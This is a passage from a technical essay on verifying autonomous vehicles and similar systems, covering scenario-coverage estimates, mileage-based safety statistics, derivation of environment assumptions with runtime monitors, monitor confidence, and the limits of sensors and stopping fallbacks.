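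The two studies are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because both results depend on the rarest known category. A category that occurs once among 9,841 scenes has an estimated probability of about 1 in 10,000, and waiting for it takes about 3 × 9,841, or 29,500, draws. A single such category would explain nearly all of the jump from 64 to 128 categories, so the jump is not evidence that more is missing from the finer catalogue.

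Roßberg and colleagues also balanced their data so that about a third of the scenes came before a lane change to the left, a third before one to the right, and a third before neither. Lane changes are much rarer in real traffic, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 in these data does not mean 1 in 10,000 on the motorway. The network assigns every scene to the nearest code, however poor the match. If cars swerved around a mattress, it would put the scene in an existing category without flagging it as new.

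Finer categories make novelty easier to notice, but they also raise the Good–Turing estimate, even when the road is the same. If the engineers merge the 40 categories that occurred once into a class called "other", no category occurs exactly once and the estimate falls from 0.4% to zero. If they instead record every distance to the millimetre, each scene becomes its own category and the estimate rises to 100%.

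Measured coverage can vary widely with the classification scheme. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving. In one coarse scheme, the segments covered 97% of the classes and missed one. In the full scheme, 3,702 classes had no example, which was too many to analyze in detail.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same tendency in data from wearable motion sensors. They measured the share of data in categories with fewer than a chosen number of examples. This share grew when they divided 14 activities, such as walking, into 44 categories by the sensor's tilt and then into 78 by the intensity of movement. Of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, about 95% fell into categories with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing method,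 but they calculated these results from the observed frequencies. This calculation works for rare categories but gives any category with no examples a share of zero.

A sensible standard is to put scenes in the same category if the same action is right in all of them. This follows Damm and Finkbeiner's idea of relevance. The unseen share then estimates how often the car will meet a situation for which nobody has worked out the right response.

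### Counting miles instead

Engineers can do without categories altogether if they count harm per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

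without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Hauer and colleagues cite an even larger figure, 6.61 billion kilometres, which other researchers had derived from the distance between fatal accidents on German motorways.

In 2016 such distances seemed too long for driving alone to demonstrate safety. But in February 2026 Waymo reported a total of nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, so a large fleet can now cover the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated.

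A count of deaths per mile includes crashes with things missing from every catalogue, but the result applies only to the roads and software used for those miles. Waymo's cars have driven mostly in cities, while the American death rate includes motorways and country roads. The company has also changed its software many times. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

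Deaths are also a coarse measure of safety. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds to the mileage but not to the death count.

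## Deriving the assumptions a system depends on and monitoring them

To decide whether the scene ahead is of a new kind, a car needs a condition it can check while driving, such as a limit on how fast a lorry in the next lane is drifting towards it. An estimate that one scene in 250 is new doesn't identify which ones are. Introspective environment modelling looks for such conditions by analysing the system instead of its surroundings. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry introduced the idea in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, and Seshia formalised it in 2019. The engineer starts from the controller and the sensors and works out what the environment must or must not do for the system to stay safe. The result is an environment assumption Ψ, a condition under which the system provably meets its specification. A runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the controller, then checks whether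 Ψ still holds.

### What the sensors can vouch for

The system has its own state x_S, receives sensor readings y and issues outputs z. The specification that people want, written Φ*, concerns the environment's variables x_E, for instance the distance to every object. Nobody has a complete list of those variables, so the engineer verifies a substitute Φ that mentions only x_S, y and z. Seshia states the problem like this: given a system S, a sensor model Σ and a specification Φ, find a condition Ψ(x_S, y, z) such that

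S satisfies Ψ → Φ in every environment consistent with Σ.

The sensor model Σ is the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors can physically produce. For example, a lidar with a range of 300 metres never reports an object at 400 metres. An environment is consistent with Σ if it produces only sequences in Σ.

The engineer wants the weakest Ψ available, meaning the one that rules out the fewest environments. Without this requirement, the condition "false" would solve the problem, because an implication with a false premise is always true. Checking Ψ should also take little computation, ideally with time and memory that do not grow as the drive gets longer. Ψ should fail well before Φ does, so that the system has time to react.

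For the overtaking car, the original requirement was a distance above zero to every object at all times. The substitute is

G[0,τ] [ ⋀_{o ∈ ObjSens(t)} dist(x_AV, x_o) > 0 ],

where ObjSens(t) is the set of objects that the sensors detect at the current time t, and G[0,τ] means "at every moment of the next τ seconds". The car repeats the check every few milliseconds, so a series of short guarantees can cover a long drive.

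The substitute is sound only if satisfying it implies the original requirement for those τ seconds, so every object that could touch the car within that time must already be in ObjSens(t). Sufficient range is easier to guarantee than line of sight. If the car needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop, an oncoming vehicle at 30 m/s covers 120 metres in that time, so it matters only if it starts within 160 metres, which a 300-metre lidar covers. But a queue of cars hides whatever is behind it, and a pedestrian can step out between two of them in much less than 4 seconds. The car would have to add a phantom at each hidden edge, as in set-based prediction, and these phantoms still would not account for a mattress sliding off the roof of a visible car. Seshia avoids these problems by assuming that the lidar covers the whole scene and measures perfectly, so that ObjSens equals Obj.

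### Two speed limits for the next lane

In Seshia's example, the autonomous car drives at 20 m/s past a slow line of five cars, A to E, in the lane to its right. Its strategy is to drive straight on and to brake to a stop if something moves into its path. Seshia takes its braking distance to be 40 metres and its braking time to be 2 seconds. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars at most 2 metres, so two cars in the middle of their lanes have 1 metre between their sides. The resulting assumption is

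G[0,Δ] (v_A < 1 ∧ v_B < 0.5),

where v_A and v_B are the sideways speeds of A and B in metres per second, and Δ is the time between two sensor samples. Cars C, D and E are beyond the braking distance and may do anything. The monitor has only two comparisons to make per sample.

The example gives no positions for A and B. The limits fit cars that are 20 and 40 metres ahead, since the autonomous car would reach them after 1 and 2 seconds if it kept driving at 20 m/s. But a car that keeps its speed doesn't stop. If it brakes evenly to a standstill, its average speed is 10 m/s, so the 40 metres take 4 seconds, at a deceleration of 5 m/s². After t seconds it has covered

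20t − 2.5t² metres.

It therefore reaches A after 1.17 seconds and B after 4 seconds. To stay out of its path for that long, A must move sideways at less than 1/1.17, or about 0.85 m/s, and B at less than 0.25 m/s. Braking gives the other cars more time to move into its path.

The limit for A is still too generous, because the autonomous car has to get all the way past. If both cars are 4.5 metres long and A is almost stationary, the front of the autonomous car must travel another 9 metres after reaching A's rear bumper. While braking, it has done so only after 1.90 seconds:

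| Calculation | Limit for A | Limit for B |
|---|---|---|
| as published | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| even braking over 4 seconds | 0.85 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| the same, with cars 4.5 m long | 0.53 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

A driver who takes 5 seconds to change lanes moves sideways at 0.6 m/s on average. If A did this, it would stay within the limits in the first two rows but still hit the side of the braking car after 1.67 seconds.

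The formula also checks the sideways speeds only for the next few milliseconds, while the guarantee has to last until the car has stopped. If A holds its lane and then swerves when the autonomous car is alongside, the monitor raises no alarm until the swerve begins, which is too late to help. To get an earlier warning, the engineer has to assume a limit on how quickly a car's sideways speed can change, which is the same kind of number that reachable sets require.

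Seshia uses the example as an illustration and says the reasoning behind it is tedious even for such a simple scene. He concludes that algorithms should do this work instead of people, and the mistake about the braking time supports his conclusion.

### Cutting the environment's winning strategy

The algorithm Seshia describes comes from earlier work with Wenchao Li, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry on cars that hand control back to a human driver. It treats driving as a game between the system and its environment, played in discrete steps. The specification has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". The guarantees are given, but the assumptions may be missing or incomplete.

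A program first checks whether any controller could satisfy the specification whatever the environment does. If one can, no further assumption is needed and Ψ is "true". Otherwise the specification is unrealisable and the environment has a winning strategy, which means it can respond to every move of the system in a way that eventually causes a violation.

The program then represents this strategy as a graph. Each node is a situation, and each edge is a move from one situation to the next. Nodes in which the system has broken a safety rule are error nodes. The environment can also win by trapping the system forever in a cycle in which the system never achieves a required goal. The program shrinks each such cycle to a single node, also an error node, which leaves a graph with no cycles.

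A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from the start to an error. Each edge in the cut is a move that the environment must not make, so a cut can serve as an assumption. Every edge contributes one condition of the form

G (a → ¬X b),

where X means "in the next state". In words, situation b never directly follows situation a. The monitor only has to compare two consecutive states, however long the drive lasts.

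Most graphs have many cuts, so the program looks for the one with the smallest total weight. Each edge's weight represents how undesirable it is to report a violation there and hand over control. The program considers only edges at least T steps away from any error, because a cut right next to an error would give no warning.

Seshia applies this to three cars on a two-lane road divided into numbered squares, with even numbers in one lane and odd numbers in the other. Car A must follow car B, meaning that A must always be able to move to a square from which it can see B. A sees two squares ahead unless another car blocks the view. In each step, A and C can advance by up to two squares and B by one. Car C can prevent A from following B by getting between them. If C is in square 5, B in square 8 and A in square 4 or 6, C can force a violation of the requirement in one more step.

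With T = 1, the program returns three conditions, which all apply when A is in square 4, B in 6 and C in 1:

G ((p_A = 4 ∧ p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 1) → ¬X (p_B = 8 ∧ p_C = 5))

G ((p_A = 4 ∧ p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 1) → ¬X (p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 3))

G ((p_A = 4 ∧ p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 1) → ¬X (p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 5))

Here p_A, p_B and p_C are the squares that the cars occupy, and Ψ requires all three conditions. The first condition forbids B and C from moving straight into the dangerous position. The other two forbid C from advancing by one or two squares while B stays still. Drivers in a neighbouring lane do this routinely, so a monitor for Ψ would hand over control often.

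The driver also gets only one step of warning. If a step lasts one second and a driver needs 5 seconds to take over, T has to be 5. If the environment can force a failure within five steps of the start, no suitable cut exists, and the car should not take control in that situation.

Seshia acknowledges that the method is hard to scale to large graphs, works only where dividing the road into squares makes sense, and uses a highly simplified sensor model. The method is also hard to apply in an open environment because the variables p_B and p_C belong to particular cars. The agents must therefore be listed in advance, and a fourth car appears nowhere in the graph. An engineer can partly fix this by using inputs that describe the sensor's output, such as "square 5 is occupied". The formula then covers anything the sensor registers in square 5, including a mattress, but the limits on how objects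 move between squares must also be valid for a mattress.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives an assumption for an experimental aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

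The team modelled only the controller and the aircraft's movement, because the camera, the network and the weather are too complicated to model. They let the network's estimates take any value and computed which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. The program marks the states in which the aircraft has broken a rule, works backwards to all the states from which no estimate can prevent that, and forbids every estimate that leads to any of these states. The result is the weakest possible assumption for the information that the monitor receives. A network is safe with this controller if and only if it satisfies the assumption.

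For use during operation, the team generated a version that refers only to the network's estimates, because an aircraft with access to its true position wouldn't need the network. This works because the movement model is deterministic, so the starting position and the commands determine where the aircraft is. In the coarsest model, which has three bands across the taxiway, an aircraft that turns right from the centre ends up in the right-hand band, pointing right. Going straight or turning right again would take it off the taxiway. The monitor therefore accepts any estimate that makes the controller turn left, even if the estimate is otherwise wrong, and rejects the rest.

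The assumptions turned out to be small:

| Bands across the taxiway | States in the model | States in the assumption | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

A probabilistic model checker confirmed that, in the model, the aircraft with the monitor never broke either rule. But the monitor does this by aborting whenever an estimate violates the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

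With the error rates in their published code, the monitor aborts within the first two steps in about 8% of runs. An aircraft on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, wrongly turns right with a probability of about 29%, and the next estimate then fails to bring it back with a probability of about 26%. The remaining aborts follow a wrong turn to the left, which is less likely. The safety proof holds, but this combination of network and controller would abort too often to be of much use to an airline.

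The team also proved that a monitor with more information never needs a stricter assumption than one with less. A second sensor that measured the true position could therefore let the aircraft continue in situations where the estimates alone would force it to abort. With too little information, the only assumption that guarantees safety may be one that forbids everything. The movement model is also an assumption. On an icy taxiway, the aircraft may turn less than the controller commands, and a monitor that receives only the estimates then loses track of the aircraft's position.

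### Confidence in several assumptions at once

If an engineer can't analyse the controller, they can use machine learning to build the monitor. The engineer draws many scenes from a scenario program, simulates the system in each, and records the sensor readings and whether the system failed soon afterwards. A learning algorithm then learns a rule that uses recent readings to predict whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain. The engineer can also combine several monitors by majority vote. If three monitors each err in 10% of cases, independently of one another, the majority errs in 2.8%. However, monitors trained on the same simulated scenes tend to make the same mistakes, and their training doesn't cover objects missing from the simulator.

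A monitor often can't tell for certain whether an assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, let each monitor report a probability instead. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions and build a monitor for each one. They then adjust each monitor on recorded runs so that, ideally, an assumption holds in 80% of the cases in which its monitor reports 80%. Finally they combine the reports. If safety requires both of two assumptions, the simplest combination is the product:

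confidence = M₁ · M₂.

Multiplying two reports of 0.9 gives 0.81, which is exact if the assumptions fail independently. If a single cause always violates both, the true probability that both hold is 0.9 and the product is too low. If they never fail together, the true probability is 0.8 and the product is slightly too high.

The team tested this on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. One was a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must get up a hill in time. The other was an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. One of the underwater vehicle's monitors estimated whether its position and heading were in the region where the proof holds, and the other compared its recent movement with the model. In a third of the runs, a fin could get stuck, which made the vehicle turn less sharply than the model predicted.

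The table shows how well each monitor distinguished safe from unsafe outcomes. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Monitor | Car on the hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| position or starting conditions only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| agreement with the model only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination, trained on joint data | 0.76 | 0.92 |

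Combining the monitors helped in both cases. The assumptions were relevant to safety, since when one failed, only 18% of the car's runs and 6% of the underwater vehicle's ended safely. But the confidence values were sometimes too high. In the worst of ten confidence bands, the product overstated the share of safe outcomes by about 18 percentage points for both systems. The team's attempt to make the monitors more cautious worked for the underwater vehicle, but one of the car's monitors became less cautious at confidence values of 90% or more, where an operator would be most inclined to trust it.

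These measurements come from 2,002 simulated runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle. How the monitors are adjusted depends on those runs, so a value of 80% may mean something different in waters where fins get stuck more often.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

A monitor can check only the assumptions that somebody has identified. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined what researchers write down. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They then labelled each assumption by subject, often with more than one label:

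| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| the model and how well it fits | 53.8% |
| the surroundings, people, faults and outside tools | 19.0% |
| physics, actuators, timing and starting conditions | 18.7% |
| sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee. It usually depends on the system detecting what is around it, yet few papers state what their sensors must be able to do. One paper that does assumes a limit on how many measurements may go missing in any window of a given length. A monitor can check this assumption by counting missing measurements, but it cannot check a vague assumption such as "the sensors work properly" that way.

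The shares are rough because the labelling involved judgement. Li and colleagues warn that their broad label for modelling assumptions may include some about sensors, and that authors may omit assumptions for lack of space. Even so, the survey suggests that sensor models, which introspective modelling relies on most, have received little attention.

### An object that leaves no trace in the readings

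All these monitors compute their verdict from what the system can observe. Suppose two roads produce the same readings, but one is empty and the other has a thin steel cable across the lane that neither the lidar nor the camera detects. The monitor gives the same verdict on both, so it either lets the car drive into the cable or stops it on the empty road too. A better algorithm for generating Ψ can't change this, because Ψ is a function of the readings.

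The cable also exposes a gap in the formal definition. The road with the cable is consistent with Σ because it produces the same readings as an empty road, which is possible. The substitute Φ holds there because the car keeps its distance from every object it detects, but Φ* fails. A list of possible readings is therefore not enough to make the substitute sound. The sensor model must also include a claim about what is on the road when the lidar reports nothing, such as "no object thicker than 2 centimetres within 60 metres". This claim is about the environment and needs supporting evidence.

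Seshia argues that realistic sensor models are difficult to build but should be easier than environment models, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. This is a good reason to start with sensors. A laboratory can test one lidar against hundreds of materials, in fog and in rain, and every car with that lidar benefits. But a sensor's output depends on what is in front of it, so a complete sensor model would need a list of everything the sensor might encounter. The designers of the Thule radar, for example, knew their instrument well but didn't expect an echo from the moon.

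A monitor can also detect a cause by its effects. The underwater vehicle had no sensor for a stuck fin, but its monitor could detect that the vehicle was turning less than the model predicted. Similarly, a car can detect ice from slipping wheels, and a control program can detect an unknown load from a motor that draws too much current. One such check covers many causes that nobody has listed, but it works only if the hidden variable changes something measurable while there is still time to act. Ice usually does, if the car brakes lightly now and then to test the grip, but the cable has no effect on the car until the car hits it.

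Driving more slowly reduces the number of objects that matter. At 5 m/s, with the same deceleration of 5 m/s², a car stops in 2.5 metres and 1 second, and fewer things can reach it in that time. A lower speed doesn't help with the cable, except by making the impact less severe.

### Stopping is also an action

When Ψ fails, Seshia wants the system to switch to a degraded mode that satisfies a weaker specification, such as coming to a stop. But the system then has to satisfy it in an environment that differs from the one its designers assumed.

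Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, measured how well such a fallback works. They verified a delivery robot for passive safety, which forbids collisions only while the robot itself is moving. The verification assumed that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 m/s. In a simulation, one obstacle came straight towards the robot, sometimes exceeding this limit. The robot braked if the monitor detected a violation within a set distance, called the reaction radius.

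The monitor kept the robot safe in more situations than the original proof covered, but not in all of them. Some obstacles were too fast even for a robot with a large reaction radius. With too small a radius, the robot collided even with obstacles that respected the limit. The reason is clear from the distance that the robot needs:

(v_robot + v_obstacle) · t_brake + buffer.

Suppose that the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, takes 2 seconds to brake and has a buffer of 0.1 metres. It then needs a radius of 1.5 metres for an obstacle moving at 0.2 m/s and 1.9 metres for one moving at 0.4 m/s. A radius of 1.5 metres is enough only while the assumed maximum obstacle speed of 0.2 m/s holds. To choose a radius for the fallback, the designer has to assume another maximum speed, which an obstacle can also exceed.

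On a road, stopping can cause an accident. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway brakes at 5 m/s² because its monitor raises a false alarm. The driver 30 metres behind, at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. By then the car in front has slowed by 7.5 m/s. The difference in speed stays the same while both cars brake, so the car behind hits it at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). If the car in front braked at only 2 m/s², the driver behind could avoid the collision by braking at 5 m/s², but the car in front would need 225 metres to stop instead of 90. If the alarm was real and something was lying 100 metres ahead, the car would hit it.

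The usual reply is that a fallback can rely on fewer and weaker assumptions than normal operation. To brake in its own lane, a car needs working brakes, some grip and a view of the traffic behind, but it does not need to predict whether a pedestrian will wait at the kerb. If it measures the gap behind it, it can choose between hard and gentle braking. Designers can also verify the fallback before the car needs it, as Pek and colleagues do by attaching an emergency manoeuvre to every plan. These measures reduce what designers have to assume, but some assumptions remain. The emergency manoeuvre is safe only if other road users stay within the limits that applied when the car computed it, and they may have just exceeded those limits.

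The assumptions a fallback depends on vary by system. An aircraft on a quiet taxiway can stop and wait for a tug. In the air it has to keep flying, so its fallback needs a controller, working sensors and somewhere to land. A software agent can often decline to make a call, which leaves everything outside it unchanged. But if it stops after deleting a patient's record from one database and before writing it to another, the record is lost, so its designers have to decide in advance where it can safely stop.
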